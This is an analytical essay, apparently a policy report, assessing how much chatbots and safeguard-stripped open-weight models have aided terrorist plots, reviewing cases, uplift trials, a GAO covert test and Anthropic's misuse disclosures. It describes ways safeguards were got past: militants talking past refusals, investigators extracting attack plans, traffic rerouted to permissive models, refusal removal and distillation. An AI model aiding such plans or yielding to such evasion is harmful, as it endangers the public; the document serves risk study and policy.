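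Tech Against Terrorism keeps a tracker of public cases in which AI helped someone prepare for terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools, and linked them to more than 70 deaths. In its announcement, the organization doesn't list the tools or explain how it links a death to AI. If the total covers everyone killed in an attack whose perpetrators used AI at some stage, it could be far larger than the number of deaths that AI made more likely.

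The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, counts more narrowly, including operational help but not propaganda. Its *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026, identifies at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. In one recent case, police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that the teenager used AI in the planning but have released few details.

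Few terrorist attacks or plots are known to have involved AI. ICCT counted eleven cases over nearly two years and an area much larger than the EU. *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026), the annual terrorism report from Europol, the EU's police agency, counts 45 attacks in the EU in 2025 alone. ASIS International shows that this figure includes foiled and failed attempts. The two lists define their cases differently, and police don't always say which apps a suspect used, so nobody can calculate a reliable percentage.

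The use of AI to plan attacks may be growing. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a separate database of plots in which people used AI to learn about subjects from explosives to avoiding detection, to visualize the planned attack, and to refine their tactics in conversation with it. Some increase was inevitable as ordinary use of chatbots grew, and some of the recorded increase may come from investigators starting to check chat histories.

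### What the AI contributed

| Case | Tool | Kind of tool | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | ChatGPT | Hosted | Questions about explosives, ammunition and where to shop |
| Manhattan, 2025 | Not named | Unknown | Learning which chemicals to buy and mix |
| Delhi, November 2025 | ChatGPT | Hosted | Research on rockets, which the attack did not use |
| Boko Haram and its ISWAP faction | Major chatbots | Hosted | Planning, training and troubleshooting |
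| Montreal, August 2026 | Not named | Unknown | Alleged planning of a school attack |

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded. Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025) reports that seven people had minor injuries and the hotel was virtually undamaged. In the days before, he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and how to set them off, about ammunition, and about where he could legally buy guns and fireworks along his route.

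The Las Vegas sheriff called this use of AI a "game-changer" and said it was the first such case he knew of in the United States, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025). OpenAI said, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger information already public on the internet and had warned him against illegal activity. "Game-changer" seems too strong for what the police released. Livelsberger had years of special forces training, and several of his questions were about shops and state law. There is no sign in the record that he would have abandoned the attack without a chatbot.

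The Manhattan case is better evidence that AI helped someone build a bomb. Federal prosecutors accused Michael Gann, a 55-year-old from Long Island, of making at least seven explosive devices in 2025. NBC News' *Helped by AI, man built bombs he planned to detonate in Manhattan* (2025) reports that he told police he wanted to make pyrotechnics and had used AI to learn which chemicals to buy and mix. He called the process "easier than buying gun powder". He kept five devices on a rooftop in SoHo and threw others from the Williamsburg Bridge, one of which landed on subway tracks. He said he also set one off near the East River and that it frightened him.

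Gann later pleaded guilty. Unlike Livelsberger, he apparently had no relevant training, so the AI may have given him knowledge he lacked. But CBS News' *Man convicted of making explosives, throwing one onto NYC subway tracks* reports that he also learned from the internet, where his searches covered firework chemistry. Neither account names the AI tool. It could have been a hosted chatbot, an ordinary open-weight model or one with its safeguards removed, though a hosted chatbot is most likely because far more people use them.

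In the deadliest of these cases, the AI's recorded role was the least directly connected to the killings. On 10 November 2025, a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed the driver, Umar un Nabi, and 11 other people, and injured 29 (The Week, 2026). In a chargesheet filed the following May, India's National Investigation Agency alleged that one of Nabi's associates, Jasir Bilal Wani, used YouTube and ChatGPT to find out how to make a rocket, according to Telangana Today's *Delhi Red Fort blast* (2026).

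The group tested rockets in a forest in Kashmir but attacked with a car bomb. According to the chargesheet, the car bomb came from the group's own experiments and parts that Wani bought online, and ChatGPT apparently isn't mentioned as a source for it. Even for the rockets, ChatGPT was one source among several. Nabi had researched rockets himself and guided Wani, and another member supplied materials. Wani later built working rockets in front of a bomb disposal team, so he had learned how somewhere. But the reported allegations, which prosecutors still have to prove, don't include the answers he got from ChatGPT.

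These details are easily left out. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that the group used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion. The order of events is right, but most readers would conclude that ChatGPT helped with the bomb that went off. If the tracker includes the Red Fort victims, they account for up to a sixth of its 70 or more deaths.

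Other cases involve weapons that need no technical help. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, discusses a group of cases from 2025 and 2026 that includes a school stabbing in Finland and a knife attack in Tira, Israel, as well as the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs. GNET is more interested in whether long conversations with a chatbot can feed a grievance or a fixation, which could matter even in a stabbing, where the attacker needs no instructions.

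### Organised groups

The best evidence of regular use comes from West Africa, where Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, studied Boko Haram and its ISWAP faction, which is affiliated with Islamic State. The study draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to Ingram's *The Handler Was the App*. As ICCT summarizes it, the militants used chatbots to make their explosive devices more powerful and improve their tactics, and they easily got around the safeguards. Jihadist groups were also giving their regional affiliates training and guidelines on AI.

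The help was not always good. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* recounts how ISWAP used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film so that its fighters could jump over trenches. Eighteen of them died in training and eight made the jump.

Former members also told Juelich that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, though she describes its actual use of AI as "conventional". Small Wars Journal (2026) reports her view that AI may so far help such groups only with planning attacks and troubleshooting, and notes that she acknowledges the limits of her research. Former members can exaggerate or misremember, and they may not know how much of an improvement came from the chatbot. But their accounts are much stronger evidence of sustained use than a handful of questions on a dead man's phone. These groups had a motive to find models without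 safeguards, but they seem to have relied on the big commercial chatbots.

### The chat-room claim

Only one widely reported story connects an "uncensored" AI to a possible attack, and it is unverified. In January 2026, a user of a pro-ISIS chat room posted what appeared to be a conversation with such an AI about the explosives needed to destroy a building in the United States. The user said a paid version would give instructions for making explosives. Researchers for the Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online* tried the free version on 12 January and could not get step-by-step instructions from it.

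That test doesn't disprove the claim, which was about the paid version. But people in extremist chat rooms often boast, and nobody has confirmed that the conversation was genuine or that the user intended to do anything. The Counter Extremism Project did not connect the user to a plot.

Michigan Public cites the episode as anecdotal evidence of how people use altered models, but the tool was an online platform that customers could pay for in cryptocurrency, not a model the user had downloaded to a private machine. The platform's operator could therefore have kept logs and blocked the user. The platform may have been running an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, since that is a cheap way to build such a service, but the public account doesn't establish which model it was.

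### What the absence of a case shows

No company can report what someone asks a model on a private computer, but investigators have other ways of finding out. I think the absence of a known case is therefore some evidence that no one has used one of these models to plan or carry out an attack.

Las Vegas detectives recovered Livelsberger's chat history from one of his phones, according to The Black Vault's *Las Vegas police release full report on Cybertruck explosion*. After his arrest, Gann told police he had used AI. Police did not need a company's logs to discover the AI use in either case. A seized laptop that was used to run a model would contain the large model file and often saved conversations, although a careful user can delete or encrypt them.

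On rough assumptions, the absence of a known case would be decent evidence against common use of stripped models, but almost no evidence against occasional use. Suppose there were 30 cases like those in the tracker, and investigators had a 50% chance of publicly identifying the model in each. If each case had a one-in-five chance of involving a stripped model, the chance of hearing about no such case would be about 4%. If it were one in twenty, the chance would be about 47%.

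The weakest assumption is that investigators name the model half the time. In the Manhattan and Montreal cases, the public record shows only that the suspect used AI, not which model. If investigators named the model in a quarter of cases, the 4% would rise to 21%. Governments can also withhold evidence from the public after police find it. The US Defense Department classified Livelsberger's manifesto on 9 January 2025, which ended the local investigation.

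Timing weakens the inference further. Six months passed between the Delhi bombing and the chargesheet, and plots that police foil can take longer to reach court. Wani ordered some of the parts as early as December 2023, and Livelsberger and Gann both acted in the first half of 2025, before the surge in stripped models that 10a Labs recorded from November 2025. The best-documented bombing cases therefore come from a period when such models were scarcer, and any plots that used the newer ones may not have reached court yet.

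### Would terrorists bother?

Many terrorism scholars doubt that AI will change much about how terrorists attack. Terrorists have historically favoured tools that are cheap, reliable, easy to get and easy to adapt. In the 2000s, governments worried about terrorists using weapons of mass destruction, and then about terrorist cyber-attacks, while attackers were turning to knives and vehicles. On this view, generative AI speeds up propaganda and research but doesn't give terrorists an important new capability, and making a chemical or biological weapon would still take a great deal of skill. Sceptics also argue that working on imagined catastrophes takes officials' time away from the attacks that do happen.

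The record so far broadly supports them. ASIS International notes that most attacks and plots in the EU in 2025 came from lone actors or small cells using simple methods. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) finds that terrorist groups had experimented with generative AI mainly to improve what they already did, and calls their adoption relatively slow. Broekaert and Clarke criticise the assumption that any destructive tactic a new technology makes possible will transform terrorism. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

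But terrorists' preference for cheap and simple tools could also lead them to stripped models. Tech Against Terrorism points out that groups can run a stripped model offline instead of developing their own AI. Such a model is free, ready-made and beyond any company's control.

I find this a convincing reason not to rule out stripped models, but a weaker reason to predict that attackers will use them. The stripped models that are cheap and simple to run are not the most capable, and hosted chatbots are more familiar and require no installation. Neither Livelsberger nor Boko Haram's members needed a stripped model. Livelsberger kept a log of what he believed was surveillance of him, but he still typed his questions into ChatGPT. Boko Haram's members could get what they wanted from the major chatbots by talking their way past the refusals.

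That could change if hosted models become harder to fool. It may also change as police release more chat histories, because these remind people planning attacks that ChatGPT keeps records.

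## Does a model's answer help more than a search engine would?

AI can help people more than a search engine does with planning and analysis at a desk, but the evidence is much weaker for hands-on work. In the one large laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the main tasks than novices with only the internet. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of explosives, although most of the best-documented cases of attackers using AI involve bombs.

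### How marginal risk works

For a single attacker, marginal risk is the chance of success with the model minus the chance without it. This definition follows the six-step 2024 framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst first describes the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have, then sets out how large the risk already is without open models and what defences exist. The last three steps are to look for evidence of what open models add to the risk, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions and uncertainties.

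Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The study on biological weapons neither estimated the existing risk nor showed that open models increased it. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still fail to compare open models systematically with existing tools.

The difference between the two chances depends a lot on the subject. The numbers in this table are invented. They assume that an attacker first needs the right information and then has a 5% chance of completing the remaining steps, such as finding materials, assembling the weapon and avoiding arrest.

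| Invented subject | Gets the information without the model | Gets it with the model | Succeeds without the model | Succeeds with the model | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely published | 80% | 95% | 4% | 4.75% | 0.75 points |
| Scarce | 10% | 50% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 2 points |

An attacker would probably have found the widely published information anyway, so the model raises the chance of success by less than one percentage point. On the scarce subject, it makes success five times as likely. Common explosives are probably closer to the first row, because instructions have circulated in print and online for decades. Some specialist work with pathogens is probably closer to the second.

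Even perfect information could only raise the chance of success to 5% in this example, because the later steps usually fail. If the model also helped with those steps, by working out why something had failed, and doubled their chance of success to 10%, the attacker's overall chance on the widely published subject would rise from 4% to 9.5%. For subjects that anyone can look up, it therefore matters more whether a model helps people carry out instructions than whether it provides them.

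The result also depends on what the model is compared with. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, a new American open-weight model, mainly with other open-weight models. On a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam answered 61% correctly, the highest score among 13 models. GLM-5.2 scored 60.7%, so Beam adds almost nothing for someone who already has GLM-5.2.

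The result is very different when the models are compared with human experts. A score of 31% beats the median expert biologist on this test, and all 13 models scored at least 48%. Reflection's comparison is a sensible way to assess what one more release would change. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest ones, the baseline rises with each release, and nobody measures how much open models have added in total.

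### The comparison with web search

Tech Against Terrorism compared models with a search engine. Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation, explains the method in a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. For each request, software ran equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time. The testers then graded how far the model's answer went beyond those results.

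Of the 27 models in the July benchmark, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public sources. Nine gave technically accurate content that someone could act on, some of it about making explosives. Only two of the 27 had been stripped of their developers' safeguards, so at least 13 of the 15 and at least seven of the nine still had them.

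This is the most direct evidence against the claim that a quick search can find everything a model provides. But a model counted among the 15 if just one of its roughly 90 answers qualified, so the figure doesn't show how often models give such answers. The software also had only as much time as a person might spend on a comparable search. Someone planning an attack may spend weeks reading forums and watching videos, and would find more.

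On the other hand, the single-question format may understate how much a model can help. The testers presumably judged accuracy without trying out the answers, since that would have meant making the weapons. Above all, they compared documents and did not test what a person could do with either one.

### People working with and without AI

Controlled studies come closer to answering this question by comparing participants given AI with participants given only the internet. Most concern biology, and they have grown considerably since 2024.

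*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) is an early study for RAND, an American research organisation. It randomly assigned teams to plan a biological attack on paper using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The plans made with AI were not significantly more viable (p = 0.64). A gap at least that large would appear about 64% of the time even if AI made no difference.

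The study used models from summer 2023. It had only 15 teams of three, so it could have missed a small or moderate effect. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating either this study or a similar one by OpenAI as conclusive.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger study by Amazon. Researchers asked 527 people with little or no relevant training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group planned without AI on the first day and revised its plans with AI on the second. The other two groups worked for one day, one with AI and one without. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

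The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when people used AI from the start and when they used it to improve an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then gave the model more safety training and updated its filters, and the model no longer crossed the threshold in a retest.

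An impressive answer is weak evidence of uplift, as the chemical results show. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases, but the plans showed no material uplift, so people with an ordinary search engine must have produced plans that were nearly as good.

The largest gains came from written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with scores from experts, novices with AI beat experts who had the internet but no AI.

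The AI models often did better alone than the novices using them. Some of the novices' improvement may therefore have come from repeating a model's answer, which is enough for a multiple-choice test but not for laboratory work. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tests, while the other 47 typically did one computing task each.

Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Removing the safeguards would therefore have prevented few refusals on questions like these. However, the questions came from scientific tests, and a model might respond differently to someone who openly asked how to make a weapon.

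### In the laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study by Active Site, an American non-profit. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks or which materials to use.

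Seventy-six people had only the internet. Another 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

The AI group did somewhat better in other respects. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

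The models often gave wrong answers in a task that involved choosing pieces of DNA, and novices may not know enough to spot such mistakes. Both the AI group and the internet group rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Physical techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them than by reading a description. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to see their models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

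Specialists had expected a much bigger effect. Before the results came out, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records. Respondents predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. AI models' test scores had encouraged such expectations. One of the trial's authors points out in a METR post (2026) that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

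The trial still doesn't rule out a moderate effect, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Leading models have also improved a lot since summer 2025, and users have had more practice with them. I think the result is good evidence that those models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, but weak evidence about what a current model could do.

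These trials also do not cover everyone who might be dangerous. Active Site excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

None of these studies set out to test models with their safeguards removed. Most such models are small and would probably give less uplift than the leading models in these trials. The largest open-weight models, however, outscore human experts on the knowledge tests in Reflection's report. If someone removed their refusals without damaging that knowledge, I would expect gains on paper similar to those Zhang and colleagues found.

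### Explosives and the New Orleans videos

Amazon's four categories of weapon did not include conventional explosives, and the other studies were about biology. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build bombs, but they could compare plans on paper, as Amazon did, or have novices attempt a harmless chemical procedure with and without AI. Without such a study, the best available evidence is the comparison with web search and a few real cases.

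Having instructions for a weapon does not ensure that someone can use them successfully. On 1 January 2025, Shamsud-Din Jabbar killed 14 people in New Orleans by driving a truck into a crowd. He had also planted home-made bombs, but they did not go off. The Department of Justice's *Sweet Springs, Missouri Man Charged with Manufacturing Explosives* (May 2026) says that Jabbar had downloaded and used instructional videos from public social media accounts. Prosecutors have charged the man they accuse of making the videos, but no court has yet tested the allegations.

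If the account is right, Jabbar had a free video that showed someone doing the work step by step, and his bombs still failed. In the worked example, he already had the information, so more of it from a model would not have helped. A chatbot might have helped him with execution by answering questions as he worked, which a video cannot do. Former Boko Haram members described using chatbots for that kind of troubleshooting. The Active Site trial suggests that this help has limits for a novice, at least in biology and with the models of 2025.

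The same complaint describes a second case, an explosion at a house in Odessa, Missouri, in May 2026. The occupant told investigators that he had made explosive devices after watching online tutorials. Investigators believe the same man ran the account that posted them. They were still looking into the explosion when the charges were announced, and it may have been an accident. Even so, the case suggests that some people can make explosive devices using public videos alone, which limits how much a model could add.

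Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments overestimate the need for hands-on skill as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb. They believe language models can put into words much of what makes such a project succeed.

The 2011 Norwegian bombing shows that a determined person can acquire the practical skill, but it happened long before anyone could ask a chatbot for help, so it is poor evidence that a model would have made the difference. We also can't learn much from one famous success about how often others try and fail. For ordinary explosives, I think a model without safeguards would most likely save time and correct some mistakes, with a small effect on the overall chance of success. I could be wrong about this if a current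 model is good at troubleshooting.

### Do coaching and encouragement matter more?

Hadley thinks the comparison with a search engine misses much of the danger. He argues that people who make it imagine one decisive piece of information that turns a harmless person into a bomber. In his view, a model could instead refine an attacker's reasons for choosing a target, remove a doubt, or simply respond to the plan as a serious one. He writes that "small nudges compound" over a long conversation.

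In the worked example, if 100 people attempted an attack that relied on the widely published subject, about four would succeed without the model and 4.75 with its better information. Encouragement from the model would have the same effect if it raised attempts from 100 to about 119. For the scarce subject, it would have to raise attempts from 100 to 500 to match the effect of the information. Hadley's argument is therefore plausible for bombs and stronger still for knives and vehicles, which require no instructions, but it is much less convincing for pathogens.

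No one has measured whether encouragement from a model leads to more attempted attacks. ICCT points to research suggesting that the way chatbots work tends to reinforce radicalisation, but reinforcing someone's beliefs is very different from causing an attack. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because someone who looks for a model without refusals in order to plan violence has probably already partly decided to act.

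The Active Site trial provides a little indirect evidence on whether AI helps people persist. Participants with AI were more likely to start tasks, which is consistent with AI helping people past the initial obstacles. But 64 people in each group attended enough sessions to count as following the programme, so AI did not noticeably reduce dropout. The two groups also reported similar levels of frustration. The participants were paid volunteers learning laboratory skills, and a lonely person with a grievance might respond to a chatbot quite differently.

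A search engine is also the wrong baseline for encouragement, which would-be attackers can already get from people in extremist forums or private chat groups. A model may add little for someone who belongs to such a group. It could add much more for the isolated people whom Samuel Hunter of NCITE worries about, or for someone afraid of meeting an undercover officer, because a model with its safeguards removed is always available on a private computer and does not report its user to anyone.

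Removing a model's refusals may change how much it encourages an attacker more than it changes access to facts. An ordinary model often refuses to discuss an attack, and even a refusal could make someone hesitate. At the September demonstration in Congress, a model with its refusals removed told a staff member to go ahead. Researchers could measure the difference safely by having an invented user hold the same long conversations with the original model and the modified one, then counting how often each encourages violence or tries to talk the user out of it.

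## Are company-hosted models any safer?

Hosted models are safer than models whose safeguards have been removed, mainly because a company can see what its users are doing and respond. But hosted models don't reliably refuse dangerous requests. In a covert government test in spring 2026, all four leading chatbots gave investigators usable information for planning an attack.

### The covert test of four chatbots

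The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the four most-used chatbots as of April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It assigned two at random to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electricity grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in November, found that each produced a plan in under 12 hours. Each at some point refused, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators got past the safeguards.

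GAO checked the answers, unlike the organisers of the demonstrations in Congress. It used research, surveillance and expert interviews, and judged all four plans sufficient to carry out an attack. Investigators could safely check only parts of the plans, so nobody knows whether the attacks would have worked. Even so, GAO's findings are much better evidence of danger than a compliance rate.

Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that the companies objected to the test. They said that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have turned up the same material, and that they had strengthened their safeguards since May. GAO agrees that the information was not new, but says the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. That would save a lot of time, but without a comparison to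 people doing the same task unaided, "weeks or months" is only an estimate. The test is stronger evidence that the safeguards failed than of how much an attacker would gain.

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that GAO had used a paid American account, a type the company treats as lower risk and moderates differently. That is a weak defence, since an attacker in the United States could buy the same subscription.

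GAO tried one scenario per chatbot and no open-weight models, so its results can't be used to rank the companies or to compare hosted models with open ones. Tech Against Terrorism ranked both kinds, and among models with their safeguards intact, open and hosted models did not fall into separate groups. How thoroughly a developer trains a model to refuse seems to matter more than whether the weights are public.

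Hosting has an advantage when a user keeps trying after a refusal, because the company can close the account. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could get past a model's safeguards about half the time. If each attempt had the same, independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%. A company that closed an account after three failures would then cut the attacker's overall chance from 50% to about 19%. The attacker could open another account, but that takes time and leaves another record. With an open model stripped of its safeguards, no one tracks the attempts, and the first one usually works.

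In GAO's test, this advantage made little difference. One company locked the investigators' account, but only after its chatbot had provided the information. Another chatbot erased parts of a conversation about the grid, possibly by mistake.

### What a company can do after a refusal fails

A company that keeps logs can report a user to the police. Rijo (2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day, from a service with a very large number of users. OpenAI gave no baseline, so the figure doesn't show whether referrals are rising. It also doesn't show how many dangerous users the company misses.

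A host can also interrupt a conversation. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. If long, encouraging conversations are the greater danger, as Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism argues, ending them could matter more than another refusal. The feature will probably also cut off some harmless users, such as crime novelists.

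Companies also repair their safeguards. Anthropic, for example, recently added filters for requests about high-yield explosives and weapons development. Fixes made since May might have closed the gaps that GAO used, but GAO's published results predate those fixes.

### How the possible biological misuse of Claude came to light

In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked researchers who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic's own account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes five biology cases.

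The first case began in May 2026, when an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could help vaccine developers or make the virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. This combination worried Anthropic's staff enough to investigate further.

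An online platform gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models, including Anthropic's Claude, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks relaying the traffic, and told the authorities and other affected AI companies. The operator was back within days. The platform was also built to send requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model, so users may still have received answers to those requests.

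In the second case, a researcher outside the United States spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, switched to Haiku 4.5. Both are among Anthropic's weakest models, and the company estimates that they gave limited help, much of it clerical. Anthropic partly succeeded because it could decide which models would discuss the subject and could withdraw an old one, neither of which would have been possible with open weights.

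The filters did less in the other three cases. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. Nothing blocked it, because the proposal focused on weakening a virus. Two projects on venoms and toxins also went ahead largely unimpeded. This was by design, since the filters target known biological weapons and this research could lead to new medicines. Anthropic banned those researchers' accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions.

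Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, so the cases are much stronger evidence of research with possible military uses than of anyone building a weapon. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Filters cannot detect a scientist's intentions, so Anthropic concludes that companies should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users they have verified as legitimate, and should keep enough data to detect misuse. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who also wants to limit such models to trusted researchers. A developer can't limit access this way once it has published a model's weights.

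### What a ban leaves behind

The same report includes six cases involving conventional weapons, in China, Russia and Yemen. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, and within hours it asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built an offline simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

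Another user, whom Anthropic believes to be a military researcher in China, built software for suppressing air defences and connected it to a model the researcher ran on an internal network. Anthropic doesn't name that model or say whether anyone had removed its safeguards. The company presumably knew about the model only because the researcher also used Claude.

Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and it benefits from showing that its monitoring works. Nobody outside the company knows how many similar users it missed. Some of the traffic in the chikungunya case went through a service that doesn't retain conversations, which limits what any investigator can see. Still, without monitoring, the public would probably not have heard of any of these cases.

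### How much preparation time the capability gap gives

The most capable models have usually been hosted ones, so society has some time to prepare before open-weight models, which lack lasting safeguards, can do the same things. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this gap for hacking skills in July 2026. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open models matched hosted models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

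The two ends of the range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from that February. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI considers the simulation weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. The other open model it tested, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse in the same simulation than a hosted model released seven months earlier, so its gap there was longer than the headline range.

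A gap in months also doesn't show how much models improved in that time. In April 2026, two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before those jumps. The measurement also predates the release of weights for Kimi K3, another Chinese model.

In cybersecurity, defenders can use the best hosted models to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good open one. People's vulnerability to a new pathogen can't be fixed the way software can, and a few months is very little time to develop a vaccine or change the rules on dangerous materials. The same lead over open models may therefore help defenders less against weapons than against hacking.

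Nobody seems to have published an equivalent measurement for chemistry or biology, and AISI says that its result supports no conclusions about other skills. The best available substitute is general ability, in which Bengio and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that open models were less than a year behind hosted ones. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. If the gap is similar in biology, which is uncertain, open models should by now have reached roughly the level that prompted those precautions. Even that would not show that open models can help make biological weapons, because the companies acted without establishing that their own models could.

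A few tests have also compared open-weight and hosted models directly. Brent and McKelvey gave a virology test case to one open-weight model and two hosted models from 2024, and judged that all three provided accurate guidance. That suggests a small gap in written knowledge, though one case that every model passes can't measure how many months open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. The high scores of recent open-weight models on laboratory questions also suggest a small gap. There is no comparable evidence on hands-on help, where a gap would matter more. For chemistry, there seems to be no comparison even of written knowledge.

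### What closing open weights would and would not prevent

If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, people could still get the same help from existing copies. But open models would fall behind hosted models by roughly another month every month, as long as hosted models kept improving. Open models that started six months behind would be two and a half years behind after two years.

So the benefit would come almost entirely from abilities that open models don't have yet. It is probably small for common explosives, but it could be large for pathogens if future models are much better at guiding laboratory work than those in the 2025 trial.

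A halt by American companies alone would achieve much less. Both open models in AISI's comparison are Chinese, so the gap of four to seven months would have been the same if no American company had released an open model. Developers in France and the United Arab Emirates also publish weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers think China's embrace of open weights is helping it catch up with the United States, which gives it little reason to stop.

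Developers can also copy a hosted model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, they train one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says seven Chinese labs have done this covertly with Claude since February. Two of the labs it names, DeepSeek and Moonshot (the maker of Kimi), publish their models' weights. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied answers contain little biology, while Claude's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic competes with these labs, so it has an interest in this argument. If it is right, keeping weights secret would slow but not stop the spread of dangerous abilities, unless hosts also got better at detecting distillation.

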